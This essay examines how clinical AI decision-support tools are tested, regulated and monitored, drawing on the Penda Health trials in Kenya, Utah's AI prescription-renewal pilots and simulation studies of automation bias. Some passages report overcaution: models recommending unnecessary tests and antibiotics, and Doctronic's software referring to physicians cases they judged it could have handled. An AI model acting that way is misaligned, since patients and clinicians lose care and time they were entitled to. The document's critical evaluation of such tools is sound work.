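The study measured recommendations rather than spending. If a note doesn't mention a test, the doctor who examined the patient may have had good reasons to skip it, or may have ordered it without recording it there. A model asked for a plan may list things worth considering, and the researchers' software could count these as orders. Neither Stanford Health Policy nor TechTarget names the models, so it is unclear how many were recent.

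The direction of the result is believable because others have found the same thing. The doctors in the Boston clinic also wrote more cost-effective plans than AMIE. Healio's *Overly cautious ChatGPT inaccurate at prescribing correct treatment* (2024) reported that ChatGPT was more likely than emergency doctors to recommend unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics. But over-testing doesn't guarantee caution in emergencies. In another study, described in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, ChatGPT Health advised waiting a day or two in over half of the cases that needed emergency care.

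Physicians Practice (2026), however, cites a Microsoft system that reached the correct diagnosis in 56 complex cases about four times as often as physicians and spent less on tests, at $2,396 per case against $2,963. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, and the system had a budget. The tasks in the two studies also differed. A complex case requires choosing the right test, so a knowledgeable model can save money by choosing well, but in most of the 200 ordinary visits the doctor chose to order no tests.

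Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports that language models can recognise such tests when asked, though they do less well where experts disagree. Better instructions or training could therefore remove some of the unnecessary care from their treatment plans. Hospitals that earn money from each test have little reason to ask for this. The USC Schaeffer Center summarises an argument that, under that payment system, AI will probably raise total US health spending even while improving care.

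### Was the extra care useful?

A higher bill is not necessarily wasteful. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the models' plans matched clinical guidelines and included something the doctor had left out. But matching a guideline does not show that these patients would have benefited, and the notes are anonymous, so nobody can look up what happened to the patients.

A test helps if its result changes the treatment and the new treatment is better for the patient. Routine panels in people at low risk often don't meet this condition and cause false alarms. A comprehensive metabolic panel, one of the tests the models often added, has 14 measurements. If each normal range covered 95% of healthy people and the measurements were independent, about half of healthy patients (1 − 0.95¹⁴) would have at least one abnormal result. The measurements are actually related, so the share is lower, but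 each false alarm can lead to more tests, which the $314 does not include.

The value of the extra tests then depends on how often they find something treatable that the doctor would have missed. At an extra $105 per visit, finding one such case in every 100 visits would cost $10,500 per case, and finding one in 1,000 would cost $105,000, not counting the cost of following up false alarms. A hospital could estimate this rate by running a model on past visits and checking whether patients whose doctors ordered no tests were later diagnosed with a disease that the model's tests would have found. This estimate would miss diseases that nobody ever diagnosed, and it could count finding harmless ones as a success.

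Developers of diagnostic models can at least report cost and accuracy together, as *MedAction* (2026) does for 100 hard cases. A model trained to order tests step by step was right in 70% of cases at $1,011 per case, while the untrained version was right in 46% at $841. Each additional correct diagnosis therefore cost about $710. OpenAI's o3-mini cost more than either, at $1,162 per case, and was right in 62%.

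*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct answer because it used laboratory tests to check every patient for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic also saw the same patients. The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. But the physicians on site saw little or no improvement in the plans, and the revised test orders did not detect significantly more cases. Academic physicians who only read the notes had rated the revised plans more highly.

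## Testing recommendations with clinicians and patients

As the Nigerian study showed, treatment plans can look better without clearly improving care. To learn whether the software's advice helps patients, researchers eventually have to let clinicians act on it. That exposes patients to the software's mistakes, so it makes sense to first look for faults in tests that cannot hurt anyone.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | When to stop or go back |
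|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Whether the software works on live data, and how often its advice differs from what doctors do | How doctors would respond, or whether the advised treatment would have worked better | Data arrive too late, predictions are badly calibrated, or reviewers find dangerous advice |
| Simulated cases | How right and wrong advice change decisions | Effects on health, or behaviour in a busy clinic | Wrong advice does more damage than right advice does good |
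| Small supervised use | Whether clinicians see, understand and act on the advice | Small benefits and rare harms | The advice harms a patient, or clinicians miss important alerts |
| Randomised trial | The average effect on patients of giving clinicians the software | Effects too small or rare for the trial's size, or the effect of a later version | A monitoring board finds harm, or the trial reaches its planned size |

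Few products complete the last stage with patients' health as the main endpoint (three of the 1,357 FDA-authorised devices, in the count described earlier).

### Silent running

During silent running, software produces recommendations from live patient data, but the treating clinicians do not see them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than model development or formal clinical evaluation. Silent running can reveal practical faults that are not visible in old records. For example, a blood result filed under an 8:00 visit may not have reached the system until noon. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends freezing the model, then checking for missing data, slow responses, poor calibration and patients for whom the model has no adequate basis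 to advise.

A silent trial is also a clean test of accuracy for a diagnosis or forecast, because nobody acts on the model's output. It is less informative about treatments that the model recommended but doctors did not give. Judging those recommendations requires off-policy evaluation, which *AI as an intervention* recommends alongside silent trials. Experts can still review cases where the model and doctors disagreed and look for dangerous advice.

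*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) reports that silent trials vary widely and lack formal guidance. A group called Project CANAIRI is now developing that guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tested its AI Consult software, which sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Some clinicians used the software, while for others it ran without showing them its output. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the signals with the judgement of independent physicians. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment signal was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so the signals were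 informative, but a green one did not guarantee good treatment.

### Simulated cases and wrong advice

Researchers can safely study how clinicians respond to advice by giving them written cases. Some of the advice should be deliberately wrong, because a model that is right 95% of the time will make only about one mistake in 20 cases, too few to show whether clinicians catch them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), researchers in Pakistan randomised physicians to receive either ChatGPT-4o's own suggestions on six cases or suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The difference in accuracy between the groups measures the damage done by the wrong advice.

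The results can help developers decide whether to continue. Suppose clinicians choose the right treatment in 70% of cases without advice, 85% when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. If q is the share of advice that is right, the advice helps on balance when

q × 15 > (1 − q) × 30

or when q is above 67%. Software that is right in 60% of cases would make these clinicians worse, and its developers should stop there. The calculation counts every mistake equally, so advice that could kill a patient needs a stricter limit.

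Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would overrule wrong treatment advice after seeing patients' outcomes. They recruited physicians online for two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and read that an AI system had classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

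| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Physicians' rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Physicians' rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |

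In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from almost half of the patients labelled less sensitive to it. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more often. In the second experiment, physicians gave a useless drug to most of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and still believed at the end that the drug worked.

The physicians' choices hid some of the evidence about the labels. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of those 30 would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, so the labels would look right to anyone who did not separate treated from untreated patients. This does not explain the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did.

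The experiments cannot show how often this happens in hospitals. Physicians normally know much more about a patient than a single label, and Vinas and colleagues did not tell them whether anyone had validated the system. They also did not test labels from a human expert for comparison. An earlier study in the general public found the same pattern without explicitly attributing the labels to AI, so the physicians may have trusted labels in general rather than AI in particular. Either way, a hospital should not assume that its doctors will discover from experience that a recommendation is wrong.

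### Small supervised use

In the next stage, a few clinicians use the software with real patients under close supervision. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting such studies, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They compare this stage to phase 1 and 2 drug trials, which come before a large phase 3 trial. The studies should examine whether the software is safe, whether it is useful at small scale, how people work with it and what a larger trial would need. Developers can still change the software at this stage if they report the changes.

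Penda's early experience shows why the stage matters. The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a later review, in which a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000. The software may have changed between the two reviews, or the panel may have applied a stricter standard, but either way a developer's own audit is weak evidence of safety.

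Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinicians' final notes, although clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. But in 118 visits, the clinician's initial notes contained a risk that was completely gone from the final version.

The second version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the notes, and a red signal opened a pop-up. Penda gave it to half of its clinicians in January 2025. During the first month, staff who watched clinicians found that the advice often arrived late because simultaneous requests slowed the system. They rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average.

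Red alerts were also not reliably visible at first. That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the software generated several red alerts, which advised giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A few supervised sessions could have caught this display fault before so many clinicians had the software.

### The 2025 study of 39,849 visits

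Korom and colleagues used this rollout to compare clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Penda had given the software to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The study reports 39,849 visits, though the two groups in its tables add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the software, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

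After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The absolute difference in treatment errors was about seven percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 57% of visits to 49%.

These differences are substantial, but the raters could judge care only from the notes, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their notes had a median length of about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Raters also often disagreed about whether a treatment contained an error, with agreement of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

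In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that chance could explain. Penda then coached clinicians, chose a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Among clinicians with the software, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among the others, whose alerts were generated but not shown to them. A clinic that installs the software without the coaching would probably see a smaller effect.

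The study found no clear benefit to patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better (P = 0.23), but only 39% of patients answered. Some other outcomes are hard to interpret. For example, patients who got inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who got only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

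### What to randomise

If researchers randomise patients, each clinician treats some patients with the software and others without it. This design usually needs the fewest patients, but clinicians can apply what they learn from the software to patients in the control group. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the software's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and did not fall among those who didn't. Clinicians who saw the alerts had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the software pointed them out. In a trial that randomised patients, this learning would also have helped the control group. If it halved the difference between the groups, the trial would need about four times as many patients.

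Randomising clinicians largely avoids this problem, though colleagues still talk to each other. One Penda clinician wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising whole clinics or hospitals limits such sharing too, but patients at one site tend to resemble each other, so each additional patient adds less information. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect:

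design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients in each cluster, such as one clinician's patients, and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. The randomised trial that followed at Penda assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of 0.0056. Randomising 16 clinics of about 580 patients each would have given a design effect of 4.3 at the same ρ. With so few clinics, the two groups could also easily have differed by chance.

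Researchers should compare clinicians who have the software with clinicians who do not, rather than comparing the software with clinicians, because its advice affects a patient only if someone acts on it. Suppose treatment fails in 20 of 1,000 patients, and better decisions could prevent ten of those failures. The software flags eight of the ten, clinicians act on four of the alerts, and the new treatment works in three of those four patients. The failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.7%, even though the software flagged 80% of the preventable failures.

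Reports of such trials therefore have to describe how people used the software. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, a guideline that adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they tested, how it obtained its data, what expertise users needed and how its output contributed to decisions. They should also analyse the software's errors.

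### The 2026 randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics. Clinical officers train for a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Fifty-two used the second version of AI Consult, and 51 used the same record system without it. Research assistants who did not know which group each officer was in phoned patients three and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription.

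Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to treatment plans written with AI Consult (odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

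The crude and adjusted results can show opposite effects because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult patients and 9% of the control patients, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

| | With the software | Failures | Without it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 600 | 18 (3%) | 300 | 12 (4%) |
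| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 700 | 7 (1%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 21 (2.1%) | 1,000 | 19 (1.9%) |

The software prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with it because a larger share of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where patients are sicker. Something similar probably happened in Kenya. Differences between clinicians may have contributed, since a few busy clinicians with many failures can greatly raise an unadjusted failure rate.

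The adjusted result is the better estimate, because it allows for the uneven mix of clinics and was the trial's main analysis. However, it depends on a statistical model, and its confidence interval is consistent with no effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but this is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians in blocks and do not mention balancing the groups within each clinic. Balancing them this way, as Penda had in 2025, would probably have reduced the imbalance.

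### Why better advice changed so little

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. They considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 responses judged unjustified came from clinicians who had followed it fully or partly.

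This looks like the opposite of the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, in which physicians trusted the software too much. Timing may explain the difference. The physicians in the experiments saw the label before they decided, whereas a red alert flags a problem with a decision the clinician has already made. Penda had noticed during development that clinicians were uncomfortable reversing a plan they had already explained to the patient. If clinicians often don't follow good advice, a model more accurate than GPT-4o may not help patients much.

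It is also unclear how much treatment improved. Among feverish patients whose antibiotic treatment the researchers assessed, 42% in the AI Consult group and 46% in the control group were treated correctly. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% in the AI Consult group and 24% in the control group started treatment. Chance could explain both differences, but neither suggests that AI Consult improved care. As in 2025, some of the higher ratings may reflect better notes. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence supports.

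The clearest saving with AI Consult was on antibiotics, where spending was $0.15 lower per patient. Running the language model cost $0.04 per patient, not counting the system's other costs.

### Too few patients

The trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is about

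n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives about 10,800 patients per group, or about 16,200 with the trial's design effect of 1.5. The researchers analysed about 4,700 per group, so they had roughly a one in three chance of detecting such a fall. The fall from 2.0% to 1.7% in the earlier example would require about 32,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering.

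Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic, because the software would have had to prevent half of them, including those caused by disease that worsened despite good care. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

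Rare harms are even harder to detect. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. A safety monitoring board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping the trial. The researchers said that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

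Researchers can make a trial more informative by enrolling patients at higher risk, who have more bad outcomes to prevent. They can also test narrower advice and measure the decision it is meant to change, provided there is already good evidence that the decision affects patients' outcomes.

### Antibiotic prompts that changed prescribing

The INSPIRE trials took the narrower approach. When someone arrives in hospital with pneumonia, doctors often choose an extended-spectrum antibiotic in case the bacteria resist standard drugs. Most patients do not need one, and overuse encourages resistance. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) tested software that estimated each patient's risk of a resistant infection. If a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum drug for a patient whose risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard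 one instead.

The trial randomised 59 US community hospitals, 29 to the prompts and 30 to their usual efforts to limit antibiotic use. It compared prescribing before and after the change, in 96,451 patients who were not critically ill. The prompts reduced use of extended-spectrum antibiotics during the first three days in hospital by 28% relative to usual practice (rate ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.78). Length of stay and time until transfer to intensive care did not differ significantly. A companion trial in urinary tract infections found a 17% reduction.

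INSPIRE shows that software can change treatment on a large scale, but not that these patients became healthier. The hospitals with prompts also gave doctors education and feedback, so the software may not explain all of the change. Still, INSPIRE had several advantages over AI Consult. Each prompt appeared as the doctor was ordering the drug and offered one specific alternative, and the outcome was common enough to measure precisely. The software also only had to estimate the risk of a resistant infection, because doctors already knew that standard antibiotics work against bacteria that aren't resistant.

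## Authorisation, supervision and monitoring in use

Companies can usually sell clinical software without a randomised trial of its effect on patients. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to the end of 2025, 96.2% of them through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. Some software needs no authorisation. The rules that apply depend largely on how people will use the output.

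### How regulators grade software

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a scale with four categories, from I (least impact on patients) to IV (most).

| Patient's condition | Software informs care | Software drives care | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

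Software informs care if it lists options. It drives care if it guides the next step, for example by helping a doctor reach a diagnosis, and it treats or diagnoses if people act directly on its output. Diagnosis and treatment share the top level, so moving software from one to the other does not by itself raise its category.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from US device regulation if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines. It must advise a health care professional, which rules out software for patients. That professional must be able to review the basis of the advice independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

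FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of these criteria. Under the 2022 version, exempt software could offer a list of treatments but not a single recommendation. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is "clinically appropriate", provided it meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate". The exemption also depends on urgency. In the FDA's examples, summarised in Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a forecast of long-term cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device. Sepsis alerts would therefore normally be devices.

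The EU has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Its Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent body has to assess any device in class IIa or above.

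AI that needs this outside assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its developers must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, including emergency triage of patients. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 could still change the device classes and how the Act applies to them.

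An imaginary program for ovarian cancer has two versions. The first analyses an ultrasound scan and gives the surgeon the probability that the tumour is malignant. The second uses gene tests, pathology reports and past treatment to give an oncologist a recommendation for or against a PARP inhibitor.

| | Diagnostic aid | Treatment recommender |
|---|---|---|
| IMDRF category | III if it helps the surgeon decide, IV if the surgeon acts on it alone | II if it lists options, III if it guides the choice, IV if it orders the drug itself |
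| United States | A device, because it analyses an image | Possibly exempt, if the oncologist can review the basis of the advice |
| EU device class | Probably IIb or III, because missing a cancer can be fatal | Probably IIb or III, because the wrong treatment can be fatal |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

In the EU the device's class may not change, but the company needs clinical evidence for the new purpose, and pathologists' reports can no longer provide it. In the US the new function could fall outside device regulation entirely, although its advice is harder to check.

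The exemption makes most sense for software that applies a published guideline, because an oncologist can look up the guideline and see whether it fits the patient. If the advice comes from treatment effects estimated from thousands of records, the oncologist would have to judge whether the developers had removed the confounding, and can't do that during an appointment from a list of inputs and references. The experiments by Vinas and colleagues are another reason for doubt, since the physicians in them kept relying on useless labels even after seeing how patients fared.

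### Utah's prescribing pilots

In most of the US, a licensed clinician has to authorise every prescription. Utah lets a few companies' AI systems authorise prescriptions under temporary agreements that suspend parts of state law. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the programme and says that an agreement is not an endorsement. The first company, Doctronic, signed its contract in October 2025, and the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Legion followed with psychiatric drugs, and Nolla Health with acne treatments, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes. In all three pilots, doctors' supervision loosens in stages.

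| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of 192 common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs | First prescriptions and refills of topical acne treatments |
| What it may not do | Prescribe controlled substances or change treatment | Prescribe controlled substances or antipsychotics, or change doses | Prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne |
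| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | A further stage of 500 patients |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% each month | Monthly | Weekly |

A Doctronic patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the software checks the prescription against a national database. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

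The main argument for the pilot is access to care. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. Doctors also often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, so it may be fairer to compare the software with a hurried approval than with a full consultation. In May 2026 the state considered whether the software should need access to patients' health records. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of having those records against how much doctors usually know when they renew a prescription.

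However, renewing a prescription is still a treatment decision. Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, anticoagulants that some patients should stop taking a few months after a blood clot, as in the earlier example. Software can correctly confirm the drug, the dose and the absence of side effects, but still renew a prescription that the patient no longer needs. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raises a related concern about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly.

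In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the board said it had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The state refused. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This addresses the concern about immediate danger but not the concern about the pilot's later stages.

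The pilots' position under federal law is also unclear, because a state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software may be a medical device that needs FDA review before use, and that it is uncertain whether an AI may prescribe at all. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the refill programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

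### What the pilots have found

Doctronic has published results from its first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The company also reports 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. The second physician reviewed only cases that the first had not approved, so this step could only raise the figure. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

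The figures would not have met the requirements for Legion, which needs more than 98% agreement to leave the first stage and more than 99% to leave the second. Doctronic's contract lists agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its software's recommendations, again without an independent check.

Agreement between physicians and the software is only a rough guide to safety. One dangerous renewal matters more than ten disputes over paperwork, and a physician who sees the software's conclusion first may be inclined to accept it. Physicians thought Doctronic's software was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it referred on clinical grounds, and one of the company's chief executives said it could "tune the system" to approve more. The company would then be loosening a safeguard on the basis of doctors' opinions, before anyone knows how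 patients fared, although the change may be sensible.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because Doctronic was to measure most outcomes later.

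A clean record in the first stage proves little about the software acting alone, since physicians were there to stop its mistakes. The number of patients is also small. If reviewers find no dangerous decisions among n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is still about 3/n. That is 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24%, or about one in 400, after 1,250. Checking only a sample of renewals is weaker still. If the software issued 1,000 renewals a month and one was dangerous, reviewers who checked 5–10% of them would find a dangerous one only every 10 to 20 months on average.

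Sampling can therefore show whether the software's routine performance is getting worse, but it is poor at finding rare harms. To find those, a company needs to follow up every patient, or at least look for hospital admissions and deaths soon after each prescription. Doctronic has to report any harm it becomes aware of, but it may never hear about a patient who bleeds and goes to a hospital with no connection to the company.

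### Monitoring a treatment recommender

Suppose a group of hospitals uses software to advise whether patients should keep taking an anticoagulant six months after a clot. Staff could check each month whether the model's forecasts match the outcomes, but accuracy can improve while patients are harmed, as with the radiotherapy model. A useful monitoring plan therefore also tracks patients' treatment and health.

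| What to record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The advice, the treatment given and the software version | A sudden change in prescribing, or a hospital where doctors ignore the advice | More or less treatment is not good or bad in itself |
| Clots, serious bleeds and deaths in every eligible patient, by age, sex, ethnicity, kidney function and hospital | Harm to one group that the average hides | Small groups have large chance variation |
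| Overrides, with the doctor's reason | Facts that doctors know and the software lacks | Few overrides can mean good advice or automation bias |
| The same outcomes in a comparison group | Whether the software caused a change | Doctors in the comparison group may learn from colleagues who have the software |

The outcomes have to cover every eligible patient, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. Comparing patients whose doctors followed it with those whose doctors overrode it would bring back confounding by indication. A few experts would learn more by reviewing a sample of cases from both groups without knowing what the software advised.

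The best comparison group is chosen at random. If the hospitals cannot all start using the software at once, they can draw lots for the order, so that later starters serve as a comparison for earlier ones. A comparison with the previous year is easier but weaker, because a new guideline or drug could also have changed outcomes. Once every hospital has the software, the hospitals could still withhold its advice for a small random share of the patients for whom the right choice is uncertain.

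Before launch, while nobody has a stake in continuing, managers should set the rule for stopping the software. Some events should stop it at once, such as a fault in the data feed or advice to give an anticoagulant to a patient who is bleeding. For more gradual harm, a statistical limit is better. If 4% of comparison patients have a clot or serious bleed within the follow-up period, the same rate would give about 40 such patients in every 1,000. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about six, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is 59 events. With 1,000 new patients each quarter, chance alone would reach this limit only about once in 400 quarters.

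The limit would detect a large increase in harm fairly quickly. If the software raised the rate from 4% to 6%, the number of events would have a better than even chance of crossing the limit each quarter. But if the rate rose to 5%, the chance would be only about 11% per quarter, although ten more patients in every 1,000 would be harmed. Harm in a subgroup would be even harder to detect. In a subgroup with 100 patients a quarter, the limit would be ten events, and a doubling of the rate to 8% would cross it only 28% of the time. The hospitals should therefore also add up results over several quarters, with limits that allow for repeated checks. A lower limit could trigger an expert review without stopping the software.

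A rule for when to stop using the software works only if someone has the authority to apply it, and that person should not work for the vendor. Doctors also need a way to make treatment decisions without the software from the day it is switched off.

### Retraining on data the tool has shaped

Developers often retrain a model on recent records to keep it up to date. But once doctors have acted on the model's advice, those records reflect its effects as well as the patients' underlying risks.

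Suppose the anticoagulant software recommends the drug when the forecast risk of another clot is above 5%. Without the drug, 15% of high-risk patients and 4% of low-risk patients have another clot. The drug prevents 80% of these clots, so 3% of high-risk patients who take it have another. Doctors always follow the software's advice. Developers trained the first version of the model on patients who had all stopped the drug, and they retrain it each year on the latest year's outcomes.

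| Version | Forecast for high-risk patients | Forecast for low-risk patients | Who gets the drug | Clots that follow, per 100 high-risk patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 4% | High-risk patients | 3 |
| Second | 3% | 4% | Nobody | 15 |
| Third | 15% | 4% | High-risk patients | 3 |

Each version is accurate for the data it was trained on. But the second stops recommending the drug for the patients who need it, because the drug had worked so well that they looked safe. The third recommends it again. In practice, doctors would not follow every recommendation and developers would mix old and new data, so the swings would be smaller and harder to notice.

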